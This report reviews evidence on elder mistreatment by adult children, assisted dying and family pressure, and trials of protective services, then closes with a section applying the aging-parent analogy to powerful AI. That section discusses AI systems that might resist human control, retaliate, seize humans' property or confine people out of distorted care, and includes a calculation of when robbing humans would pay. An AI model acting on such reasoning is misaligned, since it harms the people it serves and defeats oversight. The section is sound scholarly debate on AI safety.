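*The Mortality of Elder Mistreatment* (1998), by Mark Lachs and colleagues, provides the best evidence that mistreatment is linked to earlier death. The researchers followed 2,812 older people in New Haven, Connecticut, and checked which ones came to the attention of adult protective services. After 13 years, 9% of those with confirmed mistreatment were still alive, compared with 40% of those the agency had never investigated. Mistreated people had about three times the odds of dying, even after the researchers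 adjusted for illness, disability and memory problems. Not all the abusers were the victims' children, and people whose health is failing fast may be easier to mistreat, so the study can't show how many deaths resulted from mistreatment by a son or daughter.

Even a small error rate in death certificates could hide more deaths caused by adult children than are recorded as killings. About half a million people aged 65 and over die in England and Wales each year. If a child's neglect or undetected violence caused 1 in 10,000 of these deaths, that would be about 50 a year, twice the maximum number of recorded killings. Nobody knows whether the true figure is higher or lower.

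### How many people name being a burden

Oregon and Canada publish unusually detailed figures on assisted dying. Oregon restricts it to people expected to die within six months, who must take the drug themselves. Canada has no such time limit and divides cases into Track 1, for people whose death is reasonably foreseeable, and Track 2, for people who have a serious and incurable condition but whose death is not reasonably foreseeable. The figures below come from Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) and Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025).

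| | Oregon, 2025 | Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted deaths | 400 | 16,499 |
| Share of all deaths | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| Median age | 76 | 77.9 |
| Named being a burden among their reasons | 39.8% | 48.4% (Track 1), 50.3% (Track 2) |

"Burden" here means a burden on family, friends or caregivers, and neither set of figures shows how many people were thinking of their children. But most of the Canadians were dependent in the ordinary sense, since about nine in ten could no longer do most daily living tasks or had become much less able to do them.

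In both places, a practitioner reports the patient's reasons and can give more than one. In Oregon, "don't know" counts as no. The share of patients there for whom burden was reported as a reason was 47.1% in 1998–2023 and has since fallen, but this may partly reflect how well doctors know their patients. The median patient had known the prescribing doctor for four weeks in 2025, compared with nine weeks in the earlier period.

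Burden is rarely the only reason recorded for an assisted death. Of about 8,000 people in Canada who named it, fewer than five had no other source of suffering and 18 had only one other. Health Canada found that Track 1 patients who named burden had 6.8 sources of suffering on average, or 5.8 excluding burden itself, compared with 5.1 for those who did not name it. These counts don't show which reason mattered most. A man with pain, breathlessness and four other troubles might have been willing to live with them if his daughter had not given up her job to care for him.

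Many dying people who never ask for help to die also feel like a burden. *Feeling Like a Burden to Others*, a review by McPherson, Wilson and Murray (2007), found that between 19% and 65% of terminally ill patients said the feeling was a significant problem. The Oregon and Canadian figures fall within that range, so they don't show that the feeling is unusually common among people who choose an assisted death. The comparison is rough because the review relied on patients' own answers, while the Oregon and Canadian figures come from practitioners' reports.

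A parent can feel like a burden even if the children have never complained. The parent may be right that providing care is exhausting a daughter, but may not know that she also thinks it has improved their relationship, as many carers in Pew's survey did.

### Pressure from relatives

Pressure differs from feeling like a burden because someone else has to apply it. A son might tell his father every day what the nursing home costs, or threaten to stop visiting if his father changes his mind.

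Canadian practitioners must judge whether each request for assisted dying is voluntary and free of external pressure. In 2024, 45 of the 22,535 reported requests, or 1 in 500, failed this requirement. These may include cases where the pressure came from someone outside the family. The count may also miss even some pressure that practitioners noticed, because they can stop an assessment as soon as a patient fails any one requirement.

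Practitioners nearly always talk to the patient, and many also consult relatives, medical records or other professionals. In about a fifth of Track 1 cases, they relied on a single source. A relative may tell the practitioner about a brother's threats, but may also be the person pressuring the patient.

Relatives may also press a parent not to go ahead. In Canada, 55 people withdrew their requests because someone important to them, such as a relative or religious leader, did not support an assisted death, while 45 failed the test for voluntariness. These figures don't show whether families hold parents back more often than they push them. A patient can openly tell a doctor that her daughter objects, but a daughter who wants her mother to die has good reason to hide it. Opposition may be undercounted too, because a parent whose children object may never make a request.

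Most patients tell their families about their request for assisted dying, as 94% did in Oregon in 2025. A child who knows about the request can object if a sibling is behind it, but a dishonest child could also use that knowledge to interfere.

### Relatives who gain from the death

A child can gain from a parent's death without having encouraged it. Nearly every child who inherits receives the money sooner if the parent dies sooner, and a child who provides care also has more free time afterward. Neither report records who inherited or how much, so researchers can't use them to test whether assisted deaths are more common where heirs have more to gain.

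The amount at stake depends on how long the parent would otherwise have lived. If a nursing home costs $8,000 a month, a death six months early leaves the heirs up to $48,000 more, and a death five years early up to $480,000 more. The financial motive could therefore be stronger in some Track 2 cases than in Oregon, where patients are expected to die within six months.

Assisted-dying laws guard against self-interested heirs mainly by restricting who can witness the request. Canada bars witnesses who expect to benefit from the will. Oregon requires two witnesses, one of whom may be a relative or an heir. These rules make it harder to forge a request, but they don't stop an heir from talking a parent into making one.

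### The dispute over safeguards

Assisted dying remains illegal in England and Wales. In June 2025 the House of Commons passed a bill to allow it for adults expected to die within six months, but the bill ran out of time in the House of Lords in April 2026. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards introduced a new version on June 17, according to the government's page on the *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* (2026). On September 11 MPs rejected the new bill, which was nearly identical to the earlier one, by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*).

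Jersey and the Isle of Man, two British islands that make their own laws, have gone further and legalised assisted dying. Jersey's law received royal assent in July, and the government expects the service to begin in late 2027 (Curphey, 2026, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*). The Isle of Man's law received royal assent in October (Curphey, 2026, *Isle of Man's Assisted Dying Bill granted Royal Assent*).

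The English bill required several checks. Humanists UK's *Parliament Act and assisted dying explained* (2026), which supports legalising assisted dying, lists a witnessed declaration, an assessment by a specially trained doctor, a seven-day wait and an assessment by a second, independent doctor. An expert panel would then have had to approve the request.

Supporters argue that such checks protect patients better than the present law does. When a woman travels from England to Switzerland to die, no English panel asks whether her son pushed her into it. Supporters also point to Oregon's record. In *Opening statement*, a submission to the Irish parliament, Oregon health official Jeanne (2023) said the data had not borne out fears about patients being uneducated or worried about money. Margaret Battin and colleagues found in 2007 that older people and those with little education were not at higher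 risk of assisted death in Oregon.

This is good evidence against the fear that assisted dying mainly affects the poor, but much weaker evidence about whether families pressure parents to choose it. A well-educated widow with a large house has more to leave than a poor one, so a greedy son has more reason to pressure her.

Opponents doubt that doctors can detect what happens at home. *Disturbing Data* (2026), by the campaign group Americans United for Life, warns of family coercion and notes that 21% of Oregon patients took the drug with no health worker or volunteer present. That percentage excludes 90 cases in which nobody recorded who was there. If they are included, the share could be anywhere from 16% to 39%. Patients can go unattended only where the law lets them take the drug alone. In Canada, a practitioner gave the drug in every case in 2024, and 68 people withdrew immediately before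 they were due to receive it.

The two sides also disagree about whether not wanting to be a burden is an acceptable reason for an assisted death. MPs voted 261 to 208 against excluding people substantially motivated by it (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2025). Someone who has always put family first may see sparing them as part of a good death, and a ban might teach patients not to mention this motive. But a parent may feel like a burden only because there is no affordable home help, and approving the request does not provide any. If British patients resembled those in Oregon and Canada, the exclusion could have affected up to half of requests, though fewer if "substantially" were read strictly.

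*Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill resources* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026), by a legal specialist who worked with two professors, sets out problems with the bill's drafting but takes no position on whether Parliament should change the law on assisted dying.

### Why few detected cases prove little

The number of people found to be under pressure depends on how often pressure occurs and how often assessors notice it:

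true rate = detected rate ÷ share of cases detected

Canada's detected rate is at most about 0.2% of requests. The true rate would be 0.4% if assessors notice half of all cases, and 2% if they notice one in ten. It would be nearly 5% if they do no better than the New York agencies that knew of about one abused older person for every 24 found in a survey. Assessors should do better because they speak to every patient, but nobody has measured how much better.

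Death records and assisted-dying registers probably miss many cases in which a parent was pressured to die. Some known victims of elder abuse did not report it even when Branch's interviewers asked them. A parent whose son has convinced them that they are a burden may sincerely tell a doctor that the decision is their own. And unlike some victims of theft, someone who dies because of pressure can't report it afterward.

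The official figures are also difficult to check later. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site critical of assisted dying, Oregon destroys the source records after each annual report, so researchers can't consult them if a relative raises a concern years later. A stronger test would be for trained interviewers to speak separately to the patient and each child before the death, in a random sample of requests. If they found hardly any pressure that the doctors had missed, the low official figures would be much more convincing.

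## Trials and service evaluations: what reduces abuse

In the United States, the main public response to elder abuse begins with a report to adult protective services (APS). Researchers have tested little of what these agencies do in response. They have tested programs for family carers somewhat more, but most of those trials were small.

### One report, from call to closure

Suppose a visiting nurse finds bruises on the arms of an 80-year-old woman with severe arthritis. The woman's refrigerator is empty, and the son who lives with her has her bank card. The nurse calls the state's APS hotline. The steps below show what usually happens next. The figures come from the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, which uses data from the National Adult Maltreatment Reporting System for the year to September 2023.

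1. **Intake.** A hotline worker asks who is involved, what happened and where. In 14 states everyone has a legal duty to report suspected abuse, while other states impose it only on certain professions. Professionals made 57% of the reports that agencies investigated, and relatives made 14%.
2. **Screening.** The worker checks whether state law covers the case. In 35 states the woman qualifies only because she has a disability. Agencies accepted 57.8% of about 1.53 million reports.
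3. **Visit.** A caseworker typically begins the investigation within a day, looks for urgent needs such as food or medical treatment, and may call the police.
4. **Finding.** The caseworker decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. Two-thirds of programs require it to be more likely true than not. The median investigation takes 36 days.
5. **Services.** The agency may arrange help such as meals, home care or legal advice. About 46% of people with a confirmed allegation receive services.
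6. **Closure.** The median case closes after 43 days.

The woman can refuse services unless a court finds that she cannot make sound decisions about her health and safety. In some states she can also end the case by refusing an investigation. Agencies attributed 6.3% of closures to the client's decision. That figure probably understates refusals, because when a client cooperates with an investigation but then turns down help, the agency may record the completed investigation as the reason for closing the case.

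Agencies investigated the circumstances of 876,236 people during the year, counting some more than once, and confirmed at least one allegation for 303,338. In about 65% of the confirmed cases the person was neglecting themselves, so there was often no abuser. Agencies confirmed 46% of allegations of self-neglect, but only 21% of physical abuse, 16% of neglect by others and 15% of financial exploitation. Many of the unconfirmed allegations may still have been true. For example, if a son who hit his mother says she fell and she agrees, the caseworker may have no evidence to contradict them.

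Children made up 23.4% of abusers in the 31 states that reported the abuser's relationship to the victim, and more than a third of abusers were unrelated. The share for children in the 1996 data was about twice as high, but the two figures aren't comparable because the newer one includes abuse of younger disabled adults.

### Rules and money in 2026

APS agencies follow state law. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Protective Services Functions and Grants Programs* (2024) introduced the first federal regulations setting standards for them, but states have until May 8, 2028 to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026), the rule sets common definitions and requires conflict-of-interest policies, state plans and annual performance data. Better data would help researchers compare states, but the rule is not a test of whether any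 service works.

Congress provided $30 million for APS and related work in fiscal 2026, as it had each year since 2023. States estimated they spent $480 million on APS from all sources in 2022, or roughly $560 for each person investigated. That $560 would buy about 27 hours of help at $20.41 an hour, the rate at which AARP values family care.

*Predicting Client Return to Adult Protective Services* (Gaeta, Gassoumis and Lovegrove, 2023) examined 1.2 million cases in 19 states and found that about one client in five returned within a year. *Who is in the revolving door?* (2020) found almost the same share, 19.9%, in one California county. A return may mean that the abuse continued, but it may also mean that someone, such as a neighbor, has learned where to report concerns.

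### Early trials that raised fears of harm

The first major trial of protective services took place in Cleveland in the 1960s. In *A Research and Demonstration Project of Protective Services*, Blenkner, Bloom and Nielsen (1971) studied 164 older people who were struggling to look after themselves. They randomly assigned each person to either a year of intensive social work or the services already available. More people in the intensive social work group entered institutions, and more died, than in the group that received the existing services.

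The trial was too small to show that well-meaning caseworkers could shorten lives by moving frail people out of their homes, though many people took the result as a warning that they could. With about 80 people in each group and a death rate near 20%, chance could produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points. Berger and Piliavin (1976) reanalyzed the results in *The Effect of Casework* and argued that the treated group had been older and frailer to begin with. We can also learn little from the trial about violent or dishonest children, because its participants mostly needed protection from their own incapacity.

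Moves into institutions are still a concern. In 18 states with data on where victims lived, 60.6% were in their own home or a relative's when the investigation began, but only 50.1% were when it closed. Some of that fall reflects missing records, and some victims would have moved anyway because their health was failing. A mother with a violent son may be safer in a care home but not want to live there.

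In *Results From an Elder Abuse Prevention Experiment in New York City*, Davis and Medina-Ariza (2001) studied public housing residents who had reported abuse to the police. Half of them, chosen at random, received a follow-up visit from a police officer and a social worker. Some housing projects, also chosen at random, received an education campaign about elder abuse. Over the following year, households that had received a visit called the police more often than those that had not.

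The extra calls could mean that the visits made things worse, for example because sons took revenge. They could also mean that victims trusted the police more. Suppose that 100 households without a visit have 60 abusive incidents in a year and report 20% of them, which makes 12 calls. Either of these outcomes in another 100 households would raise the number to 18:

- Abuse rises by half: 90 incidents × 20% reported = 18 calls
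- Abuse falls by a third: 40 incidents × 45% reported = 18 calls

Police records alone cannot separate a rise in abuse from a rise in reporting, so researchers also have to ask victims what happened. *Effects of Second Responder Programs on Repeat Incidents of Family Abuse* (Davis, Weisburd and Taylor, 2008) reviewed ten studies of similar visits, mostly to victims of partner violence. Victims who received visits were slightly more likely to call the police, but in interviews they reported about as much new abuse as other victims. This favors trust as the explanation for the extra calls, but also suggests that the visits did not reduce abuse.

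### Programs for family carers

In 2016, Baker, Francis and colleagues published *Interventions for Preventing Abuse in the Elderly*, a review in the Cochrane series, which is known for strict standards. They found only seven eligible studies, with 1,924 older people and 740 others, such as carers and nurses, and could not establish that any program reduced abuse by relatives. According to *Family caregiver mistreatment of the elderly*, another review found an effect only for programs that reduced paid carers' use of physical restraint.

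The largest trial with family carers tested START, a course in coping skills for people looking after a relative with dementia. Cooper, Barber and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 173 carers to eight sessions with a psychology graduate and 87 to usual care. START eased anxiety and depression but made no measurable difference to abuse (Meyer, Wei and colleagues, 2025). After two years, a quarter of the carers still reported significant abuse. However, the researchers had often stepped in when carers in either group described worrying behavior, which may have hidden a benefit.

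A Los Angeles pilot had a more hopeful result. *Piloting a Comprehensive Caregiver Intervention* (Wilber and Gassoumis, 2022) tested COACH, in which a trained coach helps a carer solve problems and find other support. The researchers randomly assigned 80 carers to coaching or to a notebook with the same information. About half the carers were children or grandchildren of the person they looked after. The researchers had planned home visits, but the pandemic forced the coaches to use the telephone.

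| When carers answered | Reported mistreatment, coached | Reported mistreatment, notebook only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 22.5% | 15.4% |
| Just after it | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Three months later | 0% | 23.1% |

The striking difference in the last row is based on only the 27 coached carers and 28 others who remained by then, and 23.1% works out to six people. Thirteen coached carers had dropped out. If two of them had stayed and reported mistreatment, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Coached carers may also have been more embarrassed to admit that they had shouted, after weeks of discussing good care.

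*Effectiveness of care provided by an itinerant community caregiver* (Lino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Rio de Janeiro that gave family carers a rest. A paid helper spent three hours with the older person twice a week for six months. Two-thirds of the family carers were sons or daughters. The researchers reported that carers with a helper were 10.5 times as likely to lower their risk of violence, but the confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 82.

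Even the direction of that result is doubtful, because the trial's table shows that the share of carers classed as at risk rose in both groups, from 37% to 57% in families with a helper and from 56% to 83% in the others. At best, the helper seems to have slowed an increase. Only 48 of the 81 pairs assigned to a group finished the trial, which used a screening questionnaire to measure the risk of violence rather than violence itself.

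In Hong Kong, Yan, To and colleagues (2024) tested a type of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change, working with the older people themselves (*Use of Motivational Interviewing to Intervene Elder Abuse*). The severity of abuse fell more among the 33 people who received the counseling than among the 28 who did not. But the groups already differed in severity before the program, and the analysis included far fewer than the 154 participants planned in Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Use of Motivational Interviewing for Elder Abuse Intervention*.

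The results of START and COACH fit poorly with the caregiver stress explanation of abuse. START improved carers' mood but did not reduce abuse. COACH apparently reduced mistreatment, even though carers felt no less burdened. Wilber, Gassoumis and Batista-Malat (2024) found that social support was the only risk or protective factor that COACH changed. Perhaps regular conversation with someone outside the family does more to prevent abuse than feeling less tired. The COACH result may also have been due to chance.

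### Longer help after an investigation

Six weeks is a short time to change a relationship that may have gone wrong over decades. In Maine, a program called RISE continues after Adult Protective Services (APS) has finished. An advocate works with the older person and, where appropriate, with the person who harmed them, and may help the two repair their relationship. The advocate may also bring in relatives or friends.

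Burnes, Connolly and colleagues (2023), in *RISE*, report that 94% of people referred to the program accepted it and 4.5% of those dropped out. Nearly 80% of active clients said the program had met most or almost all of their needs. These figures suggest that many victims who might turn down an investigator will accept help from someone else, though the most reluctant may never have been referred.

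*Effect of RISE on Repeat Elder Abuse and Self-Neglect Investigations* (Lewis, MacNeil and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,947 Adult Protective Services (APS) cases in two Maine counties and compared those that received the RISE program with those that did not. Cases that received RISE were significantly less likely to return to APS, after adjusting for caseworkers' tendency to refer harder cases to the program. But cases were not randomly assigned, and the people who accepted RISE may have been readier to change. A worried neighbor might also call the RISE advocate instead of APS, which would reduce repeat investigations without reducing abuse.

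A planned randomized trial should give a better answer. According to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026), researchers plan to compare APS alone with APS plus RISE among 300 people in California, Ohio and Texas. They will count repeat investigations and newly confirmed maltreatment over six months, and expect to finish in September 2027. One partner is Benjamin Rose, the Cleveland organization that ran the 1960s trial. In *Replicating the RISE-APS elder abuse and self-neglect intervention model in new contexts*, managers at three new sites warned that APS staff turnover and bureaucracy could hinder RISE.

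Other recent work is at an earlier stage. NCEA's *Elder Abuse Annual Research Compilation* (2025) lists a feasibility study of KINDER, a program to prevent mistreatment by dementia carers. Jablonski, Puga and colleagues (2024) are testing nine online coaching sessions for carers whose relatives resist being washed or dressed. At least 66% of family carers experience this resistance. The researchers randomly assign carers to start the coaching immediately or later, so all of them eventually receive it.

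### Why good trials are so hard to run

Severe abuse is uncommon enough that a trial needs a great many families to detect a change in it. Let p₁ be the share of parents who would suffer abuse without a program and p₂ the share with it. By the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of families needed in each group is

7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

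If a program cuts abuse by a third, from 3% to 2%, this gives

7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 = about 3,820

or roughly 7,600 families in all. The table shows how the total changes with the starting rate.

| What the trial counts | Starting rate | Rate after a one-third fall | Families needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreatment by a child, all older people | 3% | 2% | 7,600 |
| The same, in a higher-risk group | 6% | 4% | 3,700 |
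| Return to APS within a year | 20% | 13.3% | 970 |
| Dementia carers above the usual cut-off for abuse | 34% | 22.7% | 490 |

COACH lost 31% of its carers by the last interview. At that rate, a trial that needed 7,600 families at the end would have to start with about 11,000. Clinicians referred 636 carers to COACH, and 80 took part, so recruiting 11,000 this way would take almost 90,000 referrals. The new RISE trial, with 300 people, could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 20% to about 9%.

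Researchers need fewer families if they count common behavior such as shouting, but then the trial provides little evidence about beatings or theft. They can also recruit families already known to have problems, but the abuser may refuse to take part or stop the parent from doing so. Some families in Rio turned down free help because they distrusted the offer or did not want a stranger in the house. The RISE trial excludes people who refuse services, so its results won't apply to them.

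Warning carers that researchers must report serious harm, as happened with the dementia carers in London and Essex, also discourages honest answers. The comparison can still be fair because both groups receive the warning. But if only half of abusive carers admit what they did, a true rate of 6% looks like 3%, and the trial needs twice as many families.

### Which measures have the best support

For financial abuse, laws that let firms delay suspicious payments have the best evidence. For carers who lose their temper or neglect a parent, coaching such as COACH is the most promising option, but the evidence comes from one small trial. START is worth offering for the carer's own mental health, whether or not it reduces abuse. For parents already known to APS, longer support such as RISE has better evidence than a single police visit.

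Close cooperation between agencies can also get more abuse cases to prosecutors. *Holding Abusers Accountable* (Navarro, Gassoumis and Wilber, 2013) evaluated a Los Angeles center where APS workers, police, prosecutors and doctors review difficult cases together. Prosecutors received 22% of the financial exploitation cases that went through the center, compared with 3% of similar cases handled the usual way. That matters to a parent who wants justice or repayment, but the study did not show that exploitation became less common.

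None of these trials tested interventions based on the abuser dependency explanation, such as finding a jobless son his own place to live or treating his addiction. Coaching is designed for abusers who are trying to provide care, so it is unlikely to help a mother much if her son provides none.

Protective services can be useful even though strong trials of them are lacking. A caseworker who finds a man without food and takes him to a hospital has clearly helped him, but trials are needed to learn whether he is safer a year later. Without them, nobody can assume that the help is harmless either. A son may punish his mother after the police leave, or she may lose her home, and a study that counts only repeat reports could miss both.

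## The argument from aging parents to powerful AI

Police, doctors and banks can restrain a son who mistreats his mother because they are more powerful than he is. People who build machines more capable than themselves may one day depend on those machines as a frail parent depends on a child, perhaps with nobody more powerful to intervene. Some writers on AI are hopeful because most younger people today don't take advantage of older people, even though they could.

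This comparison supports two arguments. One is that machines could care for humans as children care for their parents. The other, which doesn't depend on affection, is that machines would leave humans alone for the same reason workers don't rob pensioners, which is that everyone gains from shared rules about property and violence.

### Affection: machines as humanity's children

Nicolas Berggruen, in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, suggests that people treat AI systems as their children and instill filial piety in them, the Confucian ideal of reverence for one's parents. He notes that Confucius thought feeding one's parents was not enough, since people also feed dogs and horses. By that standard, a daughter who keeps her father clean and fed but ignores his wishes has failed him. Berggruen concedes that the idea may sound "bizarrely romantic", and he does not explain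 how developers could carry it out.

James Mazzu's *Supertrust* (2024) outlines a method. Developers mostly try to control AI, and the text they train it on is full of that intention. Mazzu argues that a model therefore absorbs distrust of humans during pre-training, the first stage of training, and that later corrections can't reliably remove it. He wants developers to build "familial mutual trust" into that first stage, with humanity as the mother. Any controls would be temporary, like a parent's rules for a teenager.

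To illustrate the problem, Mazzu asked three models, 1,000 times each, how humans would probably act toward a superintelligent AI, what the AI's instinctive response would be, and what it would then do. The models mostly answered that humans would try to control the AI and that it would resist, dominate or retaliate. This is weak evidence, because Mazzu asked for one-word guesses about an imaginary machine and each answer shaped the next. He says his argument does not depend on it.

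Temporary controls are also a gamble. A parent who signs a power of attorney takes a similar gamble, but can cancel the document while they can still understand it.

### Law: humanity in retirement

The version of the argument that relies on law is older. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) predicted that robots would eventually do nearly all the work, and that governments could tax robot companies to pay everyone a pension. By lowering the retirement age toward birth, governments would bring about "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race."

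Moravec did not rely on the robots' goodwill to keep the pensions coming. He thought humans would need several protections:

- Only humans would vote, and their main task as voters would be to protect their benefits.
- Developers would build human rights and company law into the robots' software, so that robots would have no desire to cheat.
- "Police" clauses would make law-abiding robot companies act together against a rogue one.
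- Anti-trust clauses would split up any company that grew too large.

He also expected machines that moved into space to redesign themselves until the built-in laws lost much of their force.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson asked why the rest of society doesn't kill retirees and take their property. He answered that such a plot would be hard to organize, and that its success would make the next one easier, so everyone would fear being next. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them or resist. If robots gain power gradually, live in the same society as humans and keep the peace under the same law, Hanson sees "no more reason for them to exterminate us" than people today have for exterminating retirees.

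In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them thought that only empathy stopped younger people from killing them and taking their things, and he believes they overlooked the economic reasons. Others find those reasons unconvincing. In a 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's later work on a society of emulated human minds, the economist Bryan Caplan judged the hope that ordinary humans would become that society's retirees "much weaker than it looks."

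Two recent proposals would give AIs legal rights so that they have something to lose. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, argues that AIs with wages and property would want property to stay secure for everyone. He thinks this would hold even when human labor is worthless and humans live entirely off investments.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on trade instead. They argue that under present law humans and advanced AIs would each do best by striking first, although both would be better off at peace. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would make peace more profitable, because each side could keep gaining from small bargains. This requires humans to have something to sell, so their position is closer to that of a parent who still works than that of a retired one.

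The humans in Assadi's argument are much closer to retirees, but he makes little use of the comparison. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he said he didn't want to rely much on it because some norms about old people are specific to humans.

### Why Hinton chose a baby instead

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, draws on a different family relationship, that of a mother and her baby. He proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" and called this relationship "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

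This leaves out aging parents. A father with advanced dementia can also control much of his daughter's day, by calling out at night or refusing to eat. But Hinton has a reason to prefer the example of a baby. He told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. If children have no instinct that strong toward their parents, aging parents are a better guide to what happens when the stronger party has a weaker instinct to care. Unlike a baby, an aging parent also usually needs more help each year, as humans might if machines kept improving.

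ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton repeated the idea in Tenerife in October 2026. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether a protective drive would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. He had been more hopeful in 2025, when he said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct because they wouldn't want humans to die.

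Dana Suskind, who studies parenting, told UChicago News that AI can simulate caring but can't care. That may not matter to someone who is well looked after, but simulated care might stop when circumstances change, just as a son who only wants to inherit might stop visiting. Marie Boran (2026) argues in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that people need governance and accountability for AI, not a dated idea of motherhood.

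### The premises

The argument from aging parents needs four premises:

1. Most adult children do not harm their parents, although they could.
2. Whatever restrains them would also restrain powerful machines.
3. The machines' advantage over humans would be comparable to a child's advantage over a parent.
4. Someone outside the relationship could still step in.

The law version replaces children with working-age people and parents with retirees.

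The first premise is broadly true, since only about 3 in every 100 older people are mistreated by one of their children in a given year. The evidence is less reassuring for parents who can't report what happens to them, because half or more of the carers in several dementia studies admitted some abuse or neglect. The low rate also doesn't count children who overrule a capable parent for the parent's own good. So children avoid harming their parents more often than they meet Berggruen's standard of respecting them.

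### Whether the restraint would carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the affection version in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young later care for their parents in only a few species. Humans have long childhoods, and grown children often stayed with the family and helped raise their siblings. Old people could mind grandchildren and pass on knowledge, so people who kept their parents alive left more descendants, whereas no AI has such a history.

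Mazzu, by contrast, cites research on species "from elephants to primates" as evidence that offspring instinctively trust and protect their parents. But a calf's trust in the mother who feeds it doesn't show that grown animals provide for their aging parents.

The best answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that a machine might learn the result of this history without going through it. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who love their parents. Children can also become attached to people who aren't their biological parents, as the Dutch research on stepfathers found. Assadi thinks the values of most leading models are already closer to his own than the average person's are.

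However, Assadi is judging how models reason in words, and even a dishonest son can explain what he owes his mother. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training on human writing to give an AI preferences related to human ones only in strange, indirect ways. Human writing also records how badly people can behave. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who likens AIs to very fast children, told the NZ Herald that if AIs are observing us, "we suck."

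Hinton doesn't think today's systems put people first. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that the systems' main concern is to achieve whatever goal they have been given. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) reports that he calls them "alien beings", which fits poorly with the idea that they are humanity's children.

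Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with some form of filial love could be terrible for humans. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet most people care far more about things that once went along with having descendants, such as sex and good food. An AI trained to love its makers might likewise want something close to their welfare but different from it. It might keep people alive against their will, or give a last generation a comfortable life while preventing it from having children.

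The San Diego daughter who invited her mother for a visit and never let her go home is a mild human parallel to a powerful AI that cares for people in a distorted way. Imperfect care of this kind is common in families, and most parents survive it, so a distorted form of love need not be a disaster. But a powerful AI's mistakes could affect far more than one household, and the people in its care might not be able to contact anyone else for help, as the mother still can.

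The law version has a different problem with the second premise. Younger people have at least three reasons to leave retirees alone: they care about their own parents, they expect to grow old, and they would find it hard to organize a mass theft. Only the third clearly applies to machines. Because all three operate at once, the safety of retirees doesn't show that the third would be enough by itself. A better test would be how the majority treats people it doesn't love or expect to join, such as hated minorities. Law has often failed to protect them, though they might have fared even worse without it.

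Law doesn't seem to be the main restraint inside families. Nobody routinely checks how a child uses a power of attorney, yet surveys suggest that most children don't steal from their parents. Conscience and affection probably restrain them more than law does, and machines might lack both. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related criticism of Hanson, who expects AIs to be fairly humanlike because they will have to fill humanlike roles in the economy. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that AIs trained for those roles will have humanlike values.

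### How much fear would protect humans

In Assadi's argument about AI, becoming obsolete takes the place of growing old. If the strongest AIs robbed humans because they were useless, weaker AIs would see that newer models might one day do the same to them. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that AIs could draw a line between those that still do useful work and those that don't. Assadi replied that an AI that does useful work now could later stop being useful.

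A simple calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose that humans own a share s of all wealth. The AIs own the rest and would divide the humans' property in proportion to what each already has. Seizing it would multiply each AI's wealth by 1 ÷ (1 − s). If the seizure also creates a chance q that the AI later loses everything, the AI gains on average only if

(1 − q) ÷ (1 − s) > 1, so q < s

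If humans own 1% of the wealth, a 2% chance of being next is enough to protect them. If they own 60%, as they might when machines first take over most of the work, the chance would have to exceed 60%. On this account, humans would be safest when they owned little.

The calculation leaves out losses from a fight and damage to the economy, both of which would give AIs a reason not to rob humans. Assadi says that Russian industrial output fell by about 80% after the Bolsheviks seized land and factories. But q could be close to zero if every AI treated robbing humans as a special case.

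### Whether the gap in power is comparable

Many children who mistreat a parent have little power outside the home, and the parent may own the house. A son can control everything his mother eats, spends and hears, but he is no more powerful than the neighbors. Powerful AIs could have an advantage over everyone at once. Moravec expected superintelligent companies to steer their human customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", although he thought humans could keep legal control of the companies. Carlsmith doubts that legal and social incentives would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power.

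Assadi answers that parties with very different abilities often live under one legal system. Amazon could outmaneuver a man who sells ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his cart. Assadi also considers Katja Grace's argument that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that they can't communicate with them, and points out that AIs can talk to humans.

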